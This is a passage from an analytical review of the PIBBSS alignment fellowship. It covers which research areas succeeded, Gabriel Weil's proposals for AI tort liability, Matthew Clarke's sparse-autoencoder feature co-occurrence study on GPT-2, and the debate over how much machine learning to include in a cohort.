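### Why some projects went better

PIBBSS thought the first three areas had made valuable progress most consistently. Even there, only about half the projects (four or five out of nine) gained momentum. Results varied more in the foundations of prosaic alignment, and mentors were less excited about that work afterwards. The projects that went well there were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

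The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decision theory already asks how a rational agent should choose, in much the same terms as researchers in agent foundations. PIBBSS only had to guide such fellows towards the questions that matter most for alignment.

An evolutionary biologist has a harder time explaining how a neural network learns. Natural selection acts on a population of organisms that vary and reproduce, but training usually adjusts a single network in small steps, with no obvious population and no reproduction. The biologist could treat parts of the network as competitors, or many training runs as the population, but someone who has never trained a network can't easily tell which comparison makes sense.

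This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on about five fellows and the judgement of the organisers and mentors, with no comparison group. Suppose two of the five knew machine learning and only those two succeeded. Even if success had nothing to do with knowing machine learning, the two successful fellows would be the two who knew it one time in ten.

We also can't tell how far behind the other areas were. PIBBSS believed that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. If that included about half of the 11 fellows in the three best areas, it also included between zero and five of the other nine, so the other areas could have done just as well or produced hardly anything.

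Some areas may also have faced harder tests than others. A conceptual project can look promising for a long time because no experiment contradicts it. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ammann wrote of having seen many compelling theoretical ideas fail because they lacked contact with evidence, and of not being entirely happy with PIBBSS's research output after two years.

PIBBSS still saw a reason to include prosaic projects, even though they were harder. It thought work in the first three areas would mostly help indirectly, for example by helping people foresee how AI systems will behave, whereas prosaic work was closer to a practical method of alignment. So it planned to teach fellows more about machine learning algorithms and interpretability, and to give more weight to previous exposure when choosing people for prosaic projects.

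Experience in the next two rounds partly fits the vocabulary explanation. One 2023 fellow, whom Nora and Dusan quoted anonymously, learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both talk about neurons and activations, so a shared vocabulary isn't enough for methods to carry over. But the fellow also thought biological and artificial networks might share some regularities, and saw population geometry, the study of the overall pattern of activity across many neurons, as the best candidate for a method that would carry over.

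Mathematics may need less translation than other fields. Yevgeny Liokumovich, the mathematician in the 2024 cohort, worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. According to PIBBSS, Liokumovich derived further terms in one of its central formulas. Because the theory is already mathematical, a mathematician can do this without first working out how its concepts correspond to those of their own field.

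Gabriel Weil's and Matthew Clarke's projects show in more detail what a change of field involves. Ryan Kidd of MATS named Weil's work as a highlight of the programme in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, and PIBBSS named Clarke's as a highlight of 2024. Because both projects were picked as highlights, they don't show how often such a change works.

### From climate law to AI liability

Weil's 2023 project was about tort law, which lets people sue for harm. The host of the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) introduced Weil as a law professor who mostly researched climate change law and policy. The two subjects overlap because both a polluter and a company that releases a dangerous AI system can profit while other people bear much of the harm.

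*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarises two gaps that Weil identified in current law. Victims must prove that the company was negligent, and courts can award punitive damages (payments beyond compensation for the harm) only in limited circumstances. Weil proposed closing the first gap with strict liability, which would make a company pay for the harm its system caused no matter how careful it had been.

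Punitive damages matter because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and after the worst ones there might be nobody left to sue. Weil proposed charging companies for that risk when a smaller accident happens.

Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, for an expected cost of $1 million, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. If a court would add $100 million to the damages for the smaller accident, the company faces an expected cost of $1 million in advance, equal to the expected cost of the disaster. The difficulty is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

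In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also discussed compulsory insurance and a safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages. Weil accepted that suing after harm occurs would leave gaps for other policies to fill.

The size of those gaps is still disputed. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied to three scholars who wanted liability to play a supporting role to regulation. One of the three, Ramakrishnan (2026), has since restated the case for regulation in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concluding that AI governance urgently needs rules that apply before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts able to investigate developers.

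Weil also supported a Rhode Island bill on AI liability in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), and by then claimed AI governance as a specialism. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, the bill would make developers liable for harm to people who weren't using the system. Developers would not be liable if the user was at fault, or if the system had met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same task. The second exception makes the bill weaker than full strict liability.

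Four representatives introduced another AI liability bill a year later, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), so the first one probably didn't pass. Weil was still presenting the same framework in February 2026, at an event that Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes.

Weil needed almost no machine learning for this. Lawyers already had the concepts and applied strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The case therefore fits the vocabulary explanation well, although the 2022 portfolio didn't cover law.

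### From cancer cells to language models

Clarke's 2024 project is a better test of the difficulty PIBBSS had described, because it was about the internals of a language model. Clarke had done a PhD at Cambridge on network models of breast cancer, then worked at University College London on predicting how tumours become resistant to treatment.

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers. Any one number usually reflects several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce the list accurately by combining features from a much larger set, using only a few at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many understandable features from a very simple language model.

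Features are easiest to interpret if each can be understood separately. Clarke measured which features were active together and drew the links as networks, a natural approach for someone who had spent years modelling the regulatory networks of cancer cells. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, some clusters of features were active together more often than expected by chance. One cluster covered the days of the week, and another tracked position within a web address.

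Clarke became less sure that these clusters mattered. In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, a talk that October, Clarke (2024) thought that only some of the clusters could be understood one feature at a time, so researchers might have to study the others as groups. But *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke's summary of the finished work, described the features as "largely independently interpretable". The clusters were also smaller and rarer in larger autoencoders, which suggests that they were partly a product of the method.

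Joseph Bloom, Clarke's mentor, had allowed for this. He compared sparse autoencoders to a microscope that researchers were still perfecting, and the project to examining one of the scratches on its lens. Three months was not enough to finish the project. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom asked donors for $6,400 to $18,800 to complete the experiments and write them up. Clarke posted the results in December 2024.

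The question is still open. Clarke later commented that using autoencoders to pick out groups of features probably works in only a few cases and doesn't seem scalable. Other researchers are trying to build the groups into the autoencoder. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one such design, and reports that a typical cluster of similar features in GPT-2 contains about twice as many features as it needs dimensions to capture most of its variation. This also suggests that some features belong together, though it measures their similarity rather than how often they occur together.

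Clarke stayed in alignment but changed topic. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways to stop a model from picking up bad behaviour while it learns something useful. A simple penalty on changes in the model's responses to a small set of alignment examples beat more sophisticated methods. This work has little to do with cancer, on which Clarke also kept publishing. PIBBSS had praised Clarke's scientific background for its "methodological rigor", and that rigor seems to have carried over better than any particular idea from biology. The case therefore supports recruiting people from other fields more for their research skills than for analogies from those fields.

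### The argument over machine learning

Clarke's project was the kind of mainstream interpretability work that Kidd feared in 2024 was replacing speculative basic research at PIBBSS. MATS and the AI companies already covered a lot of mainstream work, so Kidd thought PIBBSS would add most by supporting "weird ideas", which might be critical if the usual approaches to alignment failed.

Ammann, who had stepped down from running PIBBSS that June but remained on its board, agreed with much of this but defended a limited change. Ammann argued that theorists can't tell whether they are making progress unless they test their ideas on real systems. Ammann wanted roughly 10–15% of a cohort to be empirical machine-learning researchers or projects, and thought this made for a better group than 0–5%. Above 20%, Ammann would start to worry that "something essential about the PIBBSS spirit might get lost".

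An interpretability researcher who had recently mentored a fellow preferred a cohort that was 10–20% machine learning, with about half of these fellows working on interpretability. Ammann called the mentor Joseph, so this was almost certainly Joseph Bloom. At the PIBBSS retreat, Bloom had seen experimenters tell theorists about real observations and pick up new ideas from them. Bloom was also the mentor who expected highly selective programmes to lose intellectual diversity. Bloom was defending their own field, but Clarke, who came from cancer research, is a fair example of the recruits Bloom had in mind.

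Teixeira, the research director, saw recent developments as an update to the founders' vision rather than a departure from it, and included today's models among the existing systems that researchers could learn from. But Teixeira warned that these models are still only stand-ins for future AI.

Adam Scholl, another commenter on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, doubted that scientists such as Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had relied much on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Scholl asked whether PIBBSS would admit people like them. Teixeira thought it would, but suspected that Carnot and Shannon had learned from the industry around them. Teixeira also said that mentors made the final decisions on fellows. If so, the share of machine learning in a cohort depends heavily on which mentors PIBBSS invites.

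Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for a particular percentage. The 2022 results give some reason to include a few people who know machine learning, since fellows without it struggled on prosaic projects, but they don't show whether 15% is better than 25%. The ranges are also hard to apply to small cohorts. Ammann's preferred 10–15% means two or three people in a cohort of 20, but in a cohort of 12, one fellow is 8% and two are 17%, so no whole number fits.

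### What the fellows actually worked on

The table gives rough counts of the 2023 and 2024 projects that involved language models, based on the project descriptions. The narrower count includes only projects that ran experiments or took measurements on existing language models. The broader count adds projects that built on language models or discussed them.

| Projects, by fellow | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
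| Experiments or measurements on language models | 5 of 18 (28%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Any work mainly about language models | 6 of 18 (33%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

For 2024, the narrower count consists of Clarke, Aron Vallinder, Baram Sosis and Jan Bauer. The broader count adds Agustín Martínez Suñé, who combined language models with automated planning, and Euan McLean, who proposed ways to look for consciousness in language models. Counting all work on present-day machine learning would also add Wesley Erickson, who studied a standard method for training neural networks, and bring the total to seven (58%).

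PIBBSS reported more engagement with present-day systems in 2024 than in 2023, and the share of projects was also higher in 2024 on the broader measure. On the narrower measure the share barely changed, and a difference of one project would reverse which year was higher.

Both cohorts were above Ammann's 20% on either measure, and Ammann had helped to run the 2023 cohort. Ammann probably meant something narrower, such as fellows who train models or study their internal workings. Some of the 2023 experiments only required fellows to write prompts and study the answers, which an ecologist or philosopher can do with little knowledge of machine learning.

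The 2024 list gives less support to Kidd's fear about mainstream interpretability. Of the 12 fellows' projects, only Clarke's clearly belongs to that field, though Bauer's arguably does too. Kidd may have got a stronger impression from the funding request on Manifund. Teixeira acknowledged that the request's language and the choice of the first affiliates both reflected a preference for quick experiments.

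These are counts of projects, so they don't show that PIBBSS had started recruiting machine-learning specialists. Of the four fellows in the narrower 2024 count, only Clarke's background is known, and it is in biomedical research.

PIBBSS planned to restore the balance between technical and theoretical work in 2025, but no list of projects from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The 2025 track on cooperation among AI systems had places for up to six fellows, perhaps a quarter of the cohort. It could have moved the balance either way, since a game theorist might prove theorems about cooperation, while another fellow might run experiments on language models, as Vallinder did the year before. The 2025 call added mathematics and philosophy, which probably attracted more theorists.
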